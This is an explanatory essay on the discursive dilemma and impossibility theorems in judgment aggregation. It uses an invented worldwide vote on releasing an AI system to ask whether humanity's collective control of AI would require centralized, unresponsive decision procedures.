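# The discursive dilemma and human control of AI: does acting as one agent require centralized decisions?

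## How consistent people can form an inconsistent majority

The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes on several connected questions and its majority answers contradict one another, even though no member contradicts herself. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have studied the problem since the 1990s, mostly with courts and committees in mind. The dilemma also matters for the control of artificial intelligence, which many people hope humanity as a whole will keep. To control anything as a whole, humanity would need some way to turn billions of opinions into one set of answers it could act on.

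In the standard example, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager (2004) retell in *The Many as One*, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if a valid contract existed and his conduct breached it. Judge X thinks both things are true. Judge Y thinks the conduct would have been a breach, but that the contract was never valid. Judge Z thinks the contract was valid, but that the defendant kept to it.

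| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge's row is consistent, but the results in the bottom row contradict the rule that all three judges accept. By majority vote, there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, yet he is not liable.

A court has to choose between two ways of counting votes. If the judges vote on the outcome, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each issue and then apply the law to the results, he loses, even though two of the three judges would have ruled for him. The two methods usually give the same result, and Kornhauser and Sager called the exceptions the doctrinal paradox. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) worried that an unconsidered choice of method could decide a case that should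 be decided on its merits. They wanted the judges to discuss which method suited the case and then take a "metavote" on it.

The contract case is a simplified example. Kornhauser and Sager also examined real cases, but according to Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, these were too intricate for the paradox to stand out. The pattern is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though every voter ranks the three options in a consistent order. Mongin points out that Condorcet treated a ranking as a set of propositions ("A is preferable to B", and so on) and complained that the majority's propositions formed an "inconsistent system". On this reading, Condorcet had found a general problem of logic in the particular case of rankings. Grandi (2018), in *The Common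 Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds earlier versions of the judges' problem in work by Vacca from 1922 and Guilbaud from 1952. He also offers a definition that covers both Condorcet's voters and the judges, in which a paradox occurs when every individual's answers satisfy some constraint but the group's answers violate it.

Scholars often credit Kornhauser and Sager's *Unpacking the Court* (1986) with discovering the legal version of the paradox. Mongin objects that the paradox is not in that article, and dates the name to a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone and the contract case to 1993. He may be right about the name, but the 1986 article does contain a criminal appeal with the same structure. The defendant seeks to have his conviction reversed on two grounds, that the police coerced his confession and that the jury selection was improper. One judge accepts only the complaint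 about the confession, another accepts only the complaint about the jury, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore think the trial was unfair, yet each complaint fails two to one. Kornhauser and Sager call the result of voting issue by issue "a paradoxical outcome".

### From courts to any group that gives reasons

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) that any group that bases its judgments on reasons, not just a court, can fall into the same pattern. Judges are unusual only in that legal doctrine determines which questions settle which. Pettit therefore replaced "doctrinal" with "discursive". He also replaced "paradox" with "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice, not a strict paradox.

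His example is a worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. The workers agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection would work. Three workers can then split the same way the judges did. A variant in Pettit (2003), *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, adds a third condition, that the workers can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes two to one, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice. If the group reasoned from its majority views on the conditions, it would make a sacrifice that no member supports.

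The same inconsistency can arise in larger groups. When a conclusion requires several premises at once, Pettit says that a majority must accept each premise, but these majorities must not all be the same people, and only a minority of the group can accept every premise. When any single premise would be enough, as in the criminal appeal, the pattern is reversed. Only a minority accepts each premise, but together these minorities form a majority for the conclusion.

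In his 2003 chapter, Pettit grants the obvious objection that most groups never vote on reasons. People back a policy for their own motives, and a majority forms without agreeing on why. But he argues that groups can still become inconsistent as their decisions accumulate. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the earlier votes bear on the answer. The January and June majorities may have been made up of different people, and a third majority may now reject the cuts. The party can therefore end up with an inconsistent programme without ever having voted on reasons.

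Kornhauser and Sager had described a clash between two methods of counting, but Pettit's work with Christian List also recast the problem as a contradiction within a single set of answers. Mongin shows the difference by adding the legal rule to the propositions on which the court votes. All three judges accept the rule, so the court accepts it too, and the court now holds four propositions that cannot all be true. This version of the problem needs only an *agenda*, which is a set of connected yes-or-no questions, and nobody has to say which are premises and which is the conclusion. One person's answers to all the questions are her *judgment set*. A judgment set is *consistent* if all its answers can be true together, and *complete* if it leaves no question open. In the contract case, each judge's judgment set is consistent and complete, but majority voting combines them into an inconsistent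 one.

A group's majority views can be inconsistent even if its members disagree about how the questions are related. *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to judgment aggregation, gives the example of a panel of climate experts. A third of them believe that emissions are above a certain threshold, that emissions above it will bring at least two degrees of warming, and therefore that the warming will come. Another third accept the claim about emissions but reject the link to warming. The rest accept the link but think emissions are below the threshold. Two thirds of the panel accept the claim about emissions and two thirds accept the link, but two thirds deny that the warming will come.

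Pettit lists many groups that face the problem, including promotion committees, trusts, churches and governments. Mongin accepts nearly all of them but objects to including political society as a whole, which he regards as a speculative extension that rests on Pettit's own theory of deliberative democracy. Extending the list to the population of the world would be even bolder.

### Judgments, preferences and degrees of belief

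"Judgment" has a narrow meaning in this literature. List and Pettit treat it as all-or-nothing, so a person can judge that rain is probable but cannot judge to degree 0.7 that it will rain. Degrees of confidence follow other rules. Someone who is 60% sure of each of two claims, and sees no link between them, should be only 36% sure that both are true. She can consistently think each claim more likely than not while doubting that both are true. But if she must answer yes or no to each question, as voters normally must on a ballot, her answers can contradict one another.

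Judgments also differ from preferences. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager explain the difference with food. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken or has a reason to reconsider. If one says that meat is healthier and the other says that fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement should give both a reason to reconsider. Kornhauser and Sager argue that even if moral judgments were at bottom only preferences, a claim of the form "given my values, this follows" would still be a judgment, because other people can check it.

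The distinction determines whether an inconsistent majority is a problem. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Lisa wants ribs because she thinks they are better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide two to one that food quality should settle the matter, and two to one that the ribs are better. They would then go for ribs, even though two of the three want the bistro. Their votes have the same structure as the judges' votes, but the friends should still go where most of them want to go, because they don't need to agree on their reasons.

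Whether a car emissions law is needed is a different kind of question. In their second example, everyone agrees that the community should cut emissions radically if a certain forecast of warming is right, and people disagree only about the forecast. The reasons concern everyone in this case because the whole case for the policy depends on them.

### A vote on releasing an AI system

A similar case will serve for the rest of the discussion. Suppose someone asks the world's people three questions about a new and powerful AI system:

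- **P**: Can people keep the system under control?
- **Q**: Will its benefits be widely shared?
- **R**: Should its makers release it?

Everybody agrees that the makers should release the system (R) if and only if people can control it (P) and its benefits will be widely shared (Q). The figures below are invented.

| Share of people | P (control) | Q (shared benefits) | R (release) |
|---|---|---|---|
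| 34% | yes | yes | yes |
| 40% | yes | no | no |
| 26% | no | yes | no |
| Total saying yes | 74% | 60% | 34% |

A large majority of people think humanity can control the system, and a smaller majority expect the benefits to be shared. Everyone agrees that control and shared benefits together are enough for release, yet 66% reject release and 34% support it.

No one could have inferred this from the totals for P and Q alone. If the 60% who accept Q had all accepted P as well, the totals would still have been 74% and 60%, but 60% would have favored release. The result depends on how far the two majorities overlap, which separate counts for each question don't show. The problem also depends on R being a question of judgment. If people answered R by asking whether they would enjoy using the system, they would be in the position of the three friends, and a simple vote on release would be enough.

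Humanity could drop its majority view on release, on control or on the sharing of benefits, or it could keep all three and accept the contradiction. List and Pettit describe this as a choice between requiring the group's view on each question to respond to its members' views on that question and requiring the group's views as a whole to be rational. A group can insist on either, but when opinions fall as they do here, majority voting cannot satisfy both. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that "perfect integrity is impossible for groups", by which they mean that a group, unlike an ideally clear-headed person, cannot always keep its reasons and decisions consistent by voting on them.

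### Acting as one agent

Contradictory majority opinions become a serious problem when the group has to act on them. In an opinion poll, they do no harm by themselves. What philosophers mean by an agent helps explain the difference.

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) begins with a sunflower, which turns reliably towards the sun but does too little to count as an agent. An agent pursues its goals across quite varied circumstances and adjusts what it does to what it registers about them. Pettit illustrates this with a simple robot, which he and List had already used in a 2011 book. The robot's only goal is to set objects such as bottles and cups upright on a table. It scans the table, detects a bottle lying on its side, works out its distance and shape, rolls over to it, grips it and lifts it. The robot is an agent in this sense because it has a goal, represents its surroundings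 to some degree, and uses that representation to serve the goal, none of which requires consciousness.

A robot that sets fallen bottles upright can make mistakes and still be an agent. In bad lighting, it may register a standing bottle as fallen and try to lift it. The action is useless, but it follows from what the robot registered. If the robot registers the same bottle as both standing and fallen, however, it has a reason to lift the bottle and a reason to leave it alone. Because the contradiction concerns the fact that should guide its action, its representation of the table no longer explains what it does next.

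Groups can be agents too, but people can do something together without forming one. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who link hands to reach a drowning child. There is no answer to what this group would have done about a child on a crumbling cliff, because the strangers have no standing way of making plans as a group. Companies, churches and states do. Their members go along with procedures that settle what the group will do as circumstances change, and those procedures continue when the members change. This report will use *group agent* for a group organized so that it forms goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way.

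Suppose humanity had such an organization, and it gave the results of the three votes to the officials in charge of the AI system. One official reads that the system is controllable, that its benefits will be shared and that this suffices for release, so she approves the release. Another reads that humanity has rejected release, so he blocks it. Both are carrying out the will of the majority. Pettit concluded in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that groups with purposes cannot leave such conflicts unresolved. They have to make sure the group's views are rational when taken together, even if that means overriding what most members think about some question.

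For anyone who wants humanity to control AI, this leads to an uncomfortable line of thought, the *centralization argument*:

1. Humanity controls AI only if it acts as one agent.
2. An agent needs consistent judgments on connected questions.
3. No procedure that follows the members question by question guarantees consistent judgments.
4. The procedures that do guarantee them are centralized and unresponsive to what people think.
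5. So human control of AI would be centralized and unresponsive.

Step 1 is somewhat appealing to anyone who fears gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence to AI systems. No single person or state chooses this loss, and it seems that only humanity acting together could stop it. Step 2 follows from the account of agency just given. Step 3 rests on a theorem that List and Pettit published in 2002, which covers far more than majority voting. Step 4 is plausible because of cases like the vote on release, where every consistent set of answers goes against at least 60% of the world's people on one of the three questions.

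## What the impossibility theorems prove

Voting rules other than majority voting can also lead to contradictions, which makes step 3 of the centralization argument harder to dismiss. A group could require a two-thirds majority or give some members more votes than others, but economists, philosophers and mathematicians have studied such changes for more than twenty years and found that very few help.

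### The theorem of 2002

List and Pettit proved their theorem for any group of two or more people and any agenda that contains at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They impose three conditions on the *aggregation procedure*, the rule that turns the members' judgment sets into one judgment set for the group:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of judgment sets, as long as each member's own set is rational.
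- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which view. If two members swapped all their answers, the group's answers would stay the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. "Not P" counts as a proposition here, just as P does.

The theorem shows that no procedure with these three properties always gives the group a judgment set that is complete, consistent and *deductively closed*. A set is deductively closed if it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others in it. List and Pettit need closure because they use a thin notion of consistency, which forbids only accepting a proposition together with its own negation. By that definition, a set containing "P", "Q" and "not both P and Q" is consistent, even though the three can't all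 be true. Closure requires the set to include "P and Q" as well, which contradicts "not both P and Q", so the two conditions together amount to consistency in the ordinary sense.

Majority voting satisfies all three conditions. So do a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and even the perverse rule of adopting whatever the minority thinks, so the proof cannot depend on any particular threshold. It depends on one awkward pattern of opinion. Here it is for an assembly of 101 people:

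| | P | Q | P and Q | Not (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 49 others | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 49 others | no | no | no | yes |
| Total saying yes | 51 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

1. By systematicity, only the votes on a proposition matter to the group's answer on it, and the same rule applies to every proposition. By anonymity, only the number of votes matters. Two propositions with equally many supporters must therefore get the same answer.
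2. P, Q and "not (P and Q)" each have 51 supporters, so the group accepts all three or none of them.
3. Suppose it accepts all three. Because it accepts P and Q separately, closure commits it to "P and Q". But it also accepts the negation of "P and Q", so it is inconsistent.
4. Suppose it accepts none. It has not accepted "not (P and Q)", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". P follows from that, and closure requires the group to accept P, which it has not done.

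The same pattern works for any odd-sized group of three or more people, with each of the three propositions getting the smallest possible majority. For an even-sized group, List and Pettit use a similar pattern in which "P and Q" ties with its negation. The group then has to accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

Different rules fail in different ways. Under majority voting, the assembly accepts all three propositions and contradicts itself. Under a two-thirds rule, it accepts nothing in the table, so it has no view on whether P and Q are both true. Under minority rule, it accepts "P and Q", which has 50 supporters, but not P, which has 51. A single failure rules out a procedure, because universal domain requires it to handle every pattern of opinion. The theorem does not establish how often the patterns that cause these failures occur.

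### Why unequal votes do not help

A group can give up anonymity by letting some members' votes count more than others'. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and a world assembly might weight countries by population or give scientists extra votes. *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* (Pauly and van Hees, 2006) shows that the impossibility remains even when anonymity is replaced with a much weaker condition, that the group must not have a dictator. A *dictator* in this literature is a member whose judgment set the group always adopts, whatever everyone else thinks. So as long as systematicity holds, every way of distributing votes fails for some pattern of opinion unless one person's votes always decide.

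*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) identifies which agendas cause this. The main requirement is that the agenda contain three or more propositions that conflict but become consistent if any one is removed, such as P, Q and "not (P and Q)". The other requirement is technical, and nearly all agendas meet it. On agendas that meet both, the only systematic procedures that always give complete and consistent results are dictatorships and, on some of these agendas, inverse dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the opposite of one person's views.

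The number three matters because any two majorities share a member, while three majorities may have no member in common. If a group accepts two propositions by majority vote, somebody accepts both, and since that person is consistent, the two propositions cannot conflict. Grandi proves that majority voting always gives consistent results exactly when every link between the questions is a conflict between two answers. Suppose an assembly votes on whether to test an AI system for at least one year, at least two years and at least three years. Someone who wants at least three years must also want at least two, and someone who wants at least two must also want at least one. Each link rules out one pair of answers, so majority votes on the three questions will never contradict each other.

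### A veto for everyone

Systematicity is a much less natural requirement than anonymity, and List and Pettit themselves call it "undeniably a demanding condition". Groups often treat a proposition and its negation differently on purpose. A jury may need unanimity to convict, and many constitutions are harder to amend than to leave alone. A group could reasonably make the release of a dangerous technology harder to approve than to refuse.

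*Independence* is weaker than systematicity. It still requires the group's answer to a question to depend only on the members' answers to that question, but it lets the group use a different rule for each question. Under this condition, a procedure exists for the agenda P, Q and "P and Q", in which the group says yes to a proposition if every member says yes, and no otherwise.

Under this procedure, the group accepts "P and Q" only if everyone accepts both P and Q, so it also accepts P and accepts Q. Conversely, if the group accepts P and accepts Q, then everyone accepts both, so it accepts "P and Q". The three answers are therefore always consistent. The procedure is also anonymous and always yields an answer. It violates systematicity, because the group accepts P only if everyone does, while one person is enough to make it accept "not P".

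Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, show that if a procedure for this agenda satisfies independence and adopts every unanimous answer, then a yes requires the consent of everyone in some fixed set of members, and the group ignores the rest. If all members count equally, the set must include everybody. Because such procedures exist, independence alone would not have made the judges' case an impossibility. Dokow and Holzman suggest that this may explain why List and Pettit resorted to an assumption as strong as systematicity.

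The loophole would be a poor way to govern AI. In the vote on release, each of the three propositions has opponents, so if everyone had a veto, humanity would answer no to all three. These answers are consistent and agree with the majority on release, but they override 74% of people on control and 60% on benefits. A single person who doubted P could block the release even if everyone else accepted all three propositions.

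The procedure's bias towards refusal comes from the logic of the agenda, so people worried about AI can't rely on it for caution. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, show which answer must be the default for each kind of conclusion. If everyone agreed that release required only one of the two conditions, control or shared benefits, the default would have to be yes. One person who believed that either condition was met could then get the system released against the judgment of everyone else on Earth.

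### How connected questions produce a dictator

Even this unattractive procedure fails if the agenda grows slightly. Suppose people must also answer a fourth question:

- **S**: May the makers go on testing the system?

Everyone agrees that testing may continue (S) if and only if at least one of P and Q is true. In the running example, everyone accepts P or Q or both, and therefore accepts S. If everyone had a veto, humanity would accept S, because nobody rejects it, and reject both P and Q, because some people reject each. These answers are inconsistent, since S can be true only if P or Q is. "P and Q" requires a default of no and "P or Q" requires a default of yes, and no procedure can use both. Dokow and Holzman prove that, for an agenda with exactly this structure, dictatorships are the only procedures in which the group answers question by question and adopts unanimous answers.

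The important difference between the two agendas is which chains of inference they allow. One answer *conditionally entails* another if the first forces the second once some other answers on the agenda are settled. Given a yes on Q, for instance, a yes on P forces a yes on R. Given a no on R, a yes on P forces a no on Q. With only P, Q and R, a yes can force either a yes or a no, but a no can force only another no. The group can therefore safely make every yes hard to reach and every no easy. Adding S removes this asymmetry. If testing may continue, at least one condition must hold, so a no on P forces a yes on Q. Chains of inference now lead from every answer to every other, and theorists call such an agenda *path-connected* or *totally blocked*.

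Dietrich and List's proof shows how a dictator emerges from this. For the four questions here, suppose a coalition can "carry" P, meaning that the group accepts P whenever exactly the coalition's members do. Now suppose everyone accepts Q but only the coalition accepts P. Its members then also accept R, and nobody else does. The group accepts Q because everybody does, and P because the coalition carries it, so to be consistent it must accept R. By independence, votes on other questions cannot affect the group's answer on R, so the coalition can carry R whatever people think about P and Q. On a totally blocked agenda, the coalition's power spreads in this way to every answer on every question, so systematicity, which seemed too strong to assume, follows from the other conditions.

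The overlap of any two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. To see this, suppose that all members of the first coalition and nobody else accept P, and that all members of the second and nobody else accept Q. The group must accept both propositions, and therefore R, which only the people in both coalitions accept. Now suppose that the overlap of all the winning coalitions contains two people. Let one of them disagree with everyone else on some question. The group has to give an answer, so either she wins alone or the others win without her. Either way, some winning coalition leaves out one of the two, although both were supposed to belong to every winning coalition. So the overlap contains exactly one person, and the group always agrees with her.

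The dictator in this argument is the person whose answers always match the group's. The argument doesn't assume that this person seizes power or wants it, and it works for eight billion people as well as for three.

Dokow and Holzman establish exactly when this happens. Every procedure that satisfies independence and adopts unanimous answers is a dictatorship if and only if the agenda is totally blocked and is not of one special kind. In agendas of that kind, the only constraints are that certain sets of questions must receive an even, or an odd, number of yes answers. P, Q and "P and Q are both true or both false" form such an agenda. A group with an odd number of members can decide these questions by a *parity rule*, accepting whatever an odd number of members accept. The results are always consistent, but one extra supporter can turn a yes into a no. Dokow and Holzman call this way out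 "narrow and unattractive".

The exception disappears under *monotonicity*, the requirement that additional support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. Nehring and Puppe had already shown in 2002 that, with monotonicity, total blockedness alone leaves only dictatorships. Their 2007 paper also gives a simple test for agendas with independent premises and a single conclusion that depends on all of them. A non-dictatorial procedure exists only if exactly one combination of answers to the premises makes the conclusion true, or exactly one makes it false. Release passes the test when it requires both control and shared benefits. It fails if people instead agree that makers should release the system if humanity can control it and either its benefits will be widely shared or governments will compensate the losers. Three combinations then lead to release and five lead to no release,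 so only a dictatorship is possible.

The main theorems compare as follows. All of them assume universal domain and require complete and consistent judgments.

| Theorem | Agenda | Conditions on the procedure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | P, Q, "P and Q" and negations | systematicity, anonymity | nothing |
| Pauly and van Hees | the same | systematicity | dictatorship |
| Dietrich and List | a conflict among three or more propositions, not only parity links | systematicity | dictatorship or its mirror image |
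| Nehring and Puppe | independent premises, with conclusions that fail the test above | independence, monotonicity, every judgment set attainable | dictatorship |
| Dokow and Holzman | totally blocked, not only parity links | independence, unanimous answers adopted | dictatorship |

Avoiding a dictator is a low standard for a procedure meant to represent humanity. Giving everyone an equal vote is a higher standard, and fewer agendas allow it. List and Puppe (2007) report in their survey *Judgment aggregation* that an anonymous, monotonic, question-by-question procedure exists for groups of every size if and only if the agenda is not *blocked*. An agenda is blocked if a chain of inferences leads from some proposition to its negation and another chain leads back. One such loop rules out equal votes in some groups, even if the agenda is too loosely connected to force a dictatorship.

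### Gaps and near misses

A group can also leave some questions open. Dokow and Holzman show in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* that if the group's judgments must still be consistent and deductively closed but need not be complete, the same agenda conditions lead to an *oligarchy* instead of a dictatorship. In an oligarchy, the group accepts whatever a fixed set of members all accept and has no view on anything about which those members disagree.

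An oligarchy may include everyone, so equality is possible again, but only if the group adopts just the views that all its members share. In the vote on release, humanity would then hold that testing may continue, because everyone thinks so, and would have no opinion about control, benefits or release. Under the universal veto, by contrast, disagreement produced a definite no. Withholding judgment where people disagree keeps the group consistent on any agenda, but it gives the officials in charge of the AI system no instruction on whether to release it.

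Perhaps a group could live with an occasional contradiction. A procedure that failed once in a million cases would violate every theorem in the table, and hardly anyone would mind. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, asked whether this small concession opens up better procedures. They consider a group that decides P, Q and "P and Q" by the same rule, *f*. Write *x* for the list of everyone's answers on P, *y* for the list on Q, and *x* ∧ *y* for the list of people's answers on "P and Q". The group is consistent when

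*f*(*x* ∧ *y*) = *f*(*x*) ∧ *f*(*y*).

If this holds for all possible answers, *f* is either constant, so that the group gives the same answer whatever people think, or an oligarchy, in which the group answers yes only if every oligarch does. Filmus and colleagues suppose that each person answers P and Q by separate fair coin tosses and that the equation holds with probability at least 1 − ε. They prove that *f* must then agree with a constant rule or an oligarchy on all but a fraction δ of possible votes, and that δ shrinks to zero as ε does.

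The result by Filmus and colleagues is relevant to humanity because δ does not depend on the number of people. A large population therefore does not allow new kinds of nearly consistent rule. An earlier theorem by Nehama bounded the distance by roughly the cube root of *n*ε, where *n* is the size of the group. For eight billion people, that bound is informative only if contradictions are rarer than about one in eight billion.

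In a large group, the two permitted outcomes are also more similar than they sound. If ten oligarchs answer at random, they all say yes only once in 1,024 votes on average, so even a ten-member oligarchy is hard to distinguish from a group that always says no. A rule that is nearly always consistent on random votes therefore either ignores everyone almost all the time or depends on a few people.

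The weak point of this argument is its assumption that people vote as if by tossing coins. Real people influence one another, read the same news and hold opinions that go together, so the patterns that cause contradictions may be much rarer or much more common than they would be by chance. The theorem excludes rules that would be almost safe for nearly every conceivable population, but a rule that does badly on random votes could still work well for the opinions that a particular population holds.

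### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

These results resemble an impossibility theorem in economics that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow studied procedures that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required the group to follow unanimous preferences and to rank any two options based only on how its members rank those two. Only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions and always produces a ranking.

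The resemblance arises because a ranking is also a set of judgments, as Condorcet had seen. Ranking three options without ties means answering three yes-or-no questions, one for each pair. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, six are rankings and two are circular. Dokow and Holzman check that this agenda is totally blocked and that its links are not just matters of parity, so Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows directly from their own theorem. Dietrich and List derive it from their theorem in much the same way. They conclude that combining preferences is a special case of combining judgments. They leave open whether the reverse also holds, though they suspect that it would be hard to show.

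When a group ranks three or more options, majority voting can produce a cycle, and Arrow's theorem already applies. With judgments, majority voting can fail even on an agenda too simple to force a dictatorship, such as P, Q and "P and Q". A contradiction among majority opinions therefore does not prove that every question-by-question procedure must fail.

### The weight that independence carries

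Researchers have varied many of the assumptions behind these theorems. Pauly and van Hees dropped anonymity. Dokow and Holzman dropped monotonicity and then completeness. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) classifies the procedures that remain when a group need not adopt unanimous answers, and formalizes the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (Szegedy and Xu, 2015) moves from yes-or-no questions to questions with any finite number of answers. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends the dictatorship result to claims about what is possible or necessary.

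Letting people report degrees of confidence does not avoid this problem. According to *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023), if a group turns its members' probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs one question at a time, and the questions are sufficiently connected, only oligarchies are still possible.

All these results assume independence, either on its own or as part of systematicity. A serious argument for independence is that people have a reason to misstate their views if votes on one question can affect the answer to another. Someone who opposes release might deny that humanity can control the system, even though she believes it can, because a "no" on control would help to block release. List and Puppe report a result by Dietrich and List that, under universal domain, a procedure is immune to this kind of manipulation if and only if it is independent and monotonic. A group that gives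 up independence therefore has to worry about strategic voting.

Still, independence is an odd requirement for connected questions. Critics whom List and Puppe cite object that it ignores the connections, which are the source of the problem. In the vote on release, people form their views on R from their views on P and Q. Under independence, the group cannot do the same. It must settle R from the votes on R alone, so its answers on the three questions may be inconsistent.

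However, relaxing independence only partly may not be enough to avoid dictatorship. List and Puppe report a theorem by Mongin in which independence applies only to basic propositions, such as P and Q, and not to those built from them. If the agenda is sufficiently rich and the group also adopts every unanimous answer, the result is still a dictatorship.

Step 3 of the centralization argument is slightly too strong as worded, since a rule that gives every member a veto decides each question from the members' answers to it and is always consistent on a simple agenda. A corrected version is well established. When the questions on an agenda are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship can answer them one at a time, adopt every unanimous answer and guarantee a complete and consistent result. Any body that made decisions about AI for the whole world would almost certainly face such an agenda,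 since adding one question about testing was enough to create one.

The theorems still allow many procedures that consider several questions together. A group may, for example, settle its premises first and derive the rest, or choose the consistent judgment set closest to its members' views. According to Slavkovik's *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), groups can still combine their judgments despite the impossibility results, but they have too many ways of doing so, and different ways may give different answers. The theorems cannot support Step 4's claim that all procedures that guarantee consistency are centralized and unresponsive, because they imply a dictator only if independence is required, at least for the basic propositions.

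## Deciding some questions before others

A group can keep its judgments consistent by letting its answers to some questions settle its answers to others. This breaks the independence condition, so nobody has to be a dictator. But when the majority opinions on different questions are inconsistent with each other, the group must overrule the majority on at least one question, and it needs some way of choosing which.

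### Premises or conclusion

Any group with premises and a conclusion to decide can count votes in either of the court's two ways. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. In the vote on release, humanity therefore accepts P (control) and Q (shared benefits) and approves release (R), although 66% of people oppose it. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, people vote only on R. They reject release, and humanity takes no position on control or benefits.

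*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) connects the choice between these procedures with a dispute about democracy. Some theorists think a group needs to agree only on what to do, and that its members can keep their reasons to themselves. Others think a decision is legitimate only if the group can defend it with reasons it has also decided on together.

Public reasons would be useful in the vote on release, because the makers of the AI system can't learn what to change from a bare "no" on R. If people doubt that they can control the system, the makers should improve its safety. If people doubt that its benefits will be shared, someone has to change who profits from it. However, an opinion poll on P and Q would provide this information without binding anyone to the results.

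Voting on reasons can also block something that everyone wants. List imagines a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat. A third have scientific reasons, a third religious and a third economic, and each member rejects the other two kinds. Every reason fails two to one, so under the premise-based procedure the habitat gets no protection. Even if the religious reason did pass, an atheist who would happily vote to protect the habitat might object to an official statement that it deserves protection as God's creation.

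### The power to set the order

A *sequential procedure* applies the same idea to any list of connected questions. The group takes the questions in a fixed order. If its earlier answers settle a question, the group derives the answer from them. Otherwise, it votes. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which all the premises come first.

Suppose people vote on R, then P, then Q. They reject release and accept that they can control the system. Everyone agrees that control and shared benefits together would justify release, so the first two votes settle Q. Humanity must conclude that the benefits will not be widely shared, although 60% of people think they will. If people vote on Q before P, humanity must instead conclude that it cannot control the system, although 74% of people think it can.

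| Order of questions | P (control) | Q (shared benefits) | R (release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R or Q, P, R | yes | yes | yes, derived |
| R, P, Q or P, R, Q | yes | no, derived | no |
| R, Q, P or Q, R, P | no, derived | yes | no |

Whatever the order, the majority is overruled on the last question. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the outcome without voting or changing anyone's mind. A company that wanted to release the system would put R last, and a government that wanted to stop it would put R first. Either would need only a reliable opinion poll to know that this would work.

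List proves in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* that the order of decisions makes a difference only if the group's initial majority views are inconsistent or leave out something that follows from them. If those views are complete and consistent, setting the order gives no one power over the answers.

Sometimes nobody chooses the order, and the group treats its past decisions as binding. The political party that voted for tax cuts in January and defence spending in June would then have to cut other spending in September, whatever its members thought by then. Similarly, if the world's governments had declared years ago that people could control advanced AI systems, that declaration would limit what humanity could now conclude about release. An early decision can have this effect even if nobody saw the connection at the time.

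### Different questions for different people

A group can also divide the premises among its members, so that each part of the group settles the questions it knows most about. List and Pettit call this a distributed premise-based procedure. For example, engineers could decide whether people can control the AI system, and economists could decide whether its benefits will be shared. The group would then combine the two answers.

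*Collectivizing Public Reason*, a paper on groups in John Rawls's political philosophy, repeats an example by Dietrich and List that shows how this can go wrong. Adapted to the vote on release, it looks like this:

| | P (control) | Q (shared benefits) | R (release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | yes | no | no |
| Economists | no | yes | no |
| Group | yes, from the engineers | yes, from the economists | yes, derived |

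Every engineer and every economist opposes release, but the procedure approves it. Nehring (2005) proves in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* that whenever entirely separate sets of people settle two of the premises, some pattern of opinion will lead the group to override a view of the conclusion that everyone shares. The proof assumes only that accepting another premise never counts against the conclusion. The same problem often arises under a milder division of labor, in which everyone votes on everything but experts' votes count for more in their own field.

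Still, it may be right to override the unanimous opposition here. The engineers and the economists each oppose release because of their views on the other group's subject. If each group knows more about its own subject, dividing the premises between them keeps their informed opinions and discards the others. The case for this division therefore depends on how much better the experts' judgments are, and on whether people can agree on who the experts are.

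### Voting again after a contradiction

Pettit favors a procedure with no fixed order, which he calls the *straw vote*. As *Collectivizing Public Reason* describes it, the members first vote provisionally on every question. If the results are consistent, the group adopts them. Otherwise, the members discuss which answer to give up and vote again.

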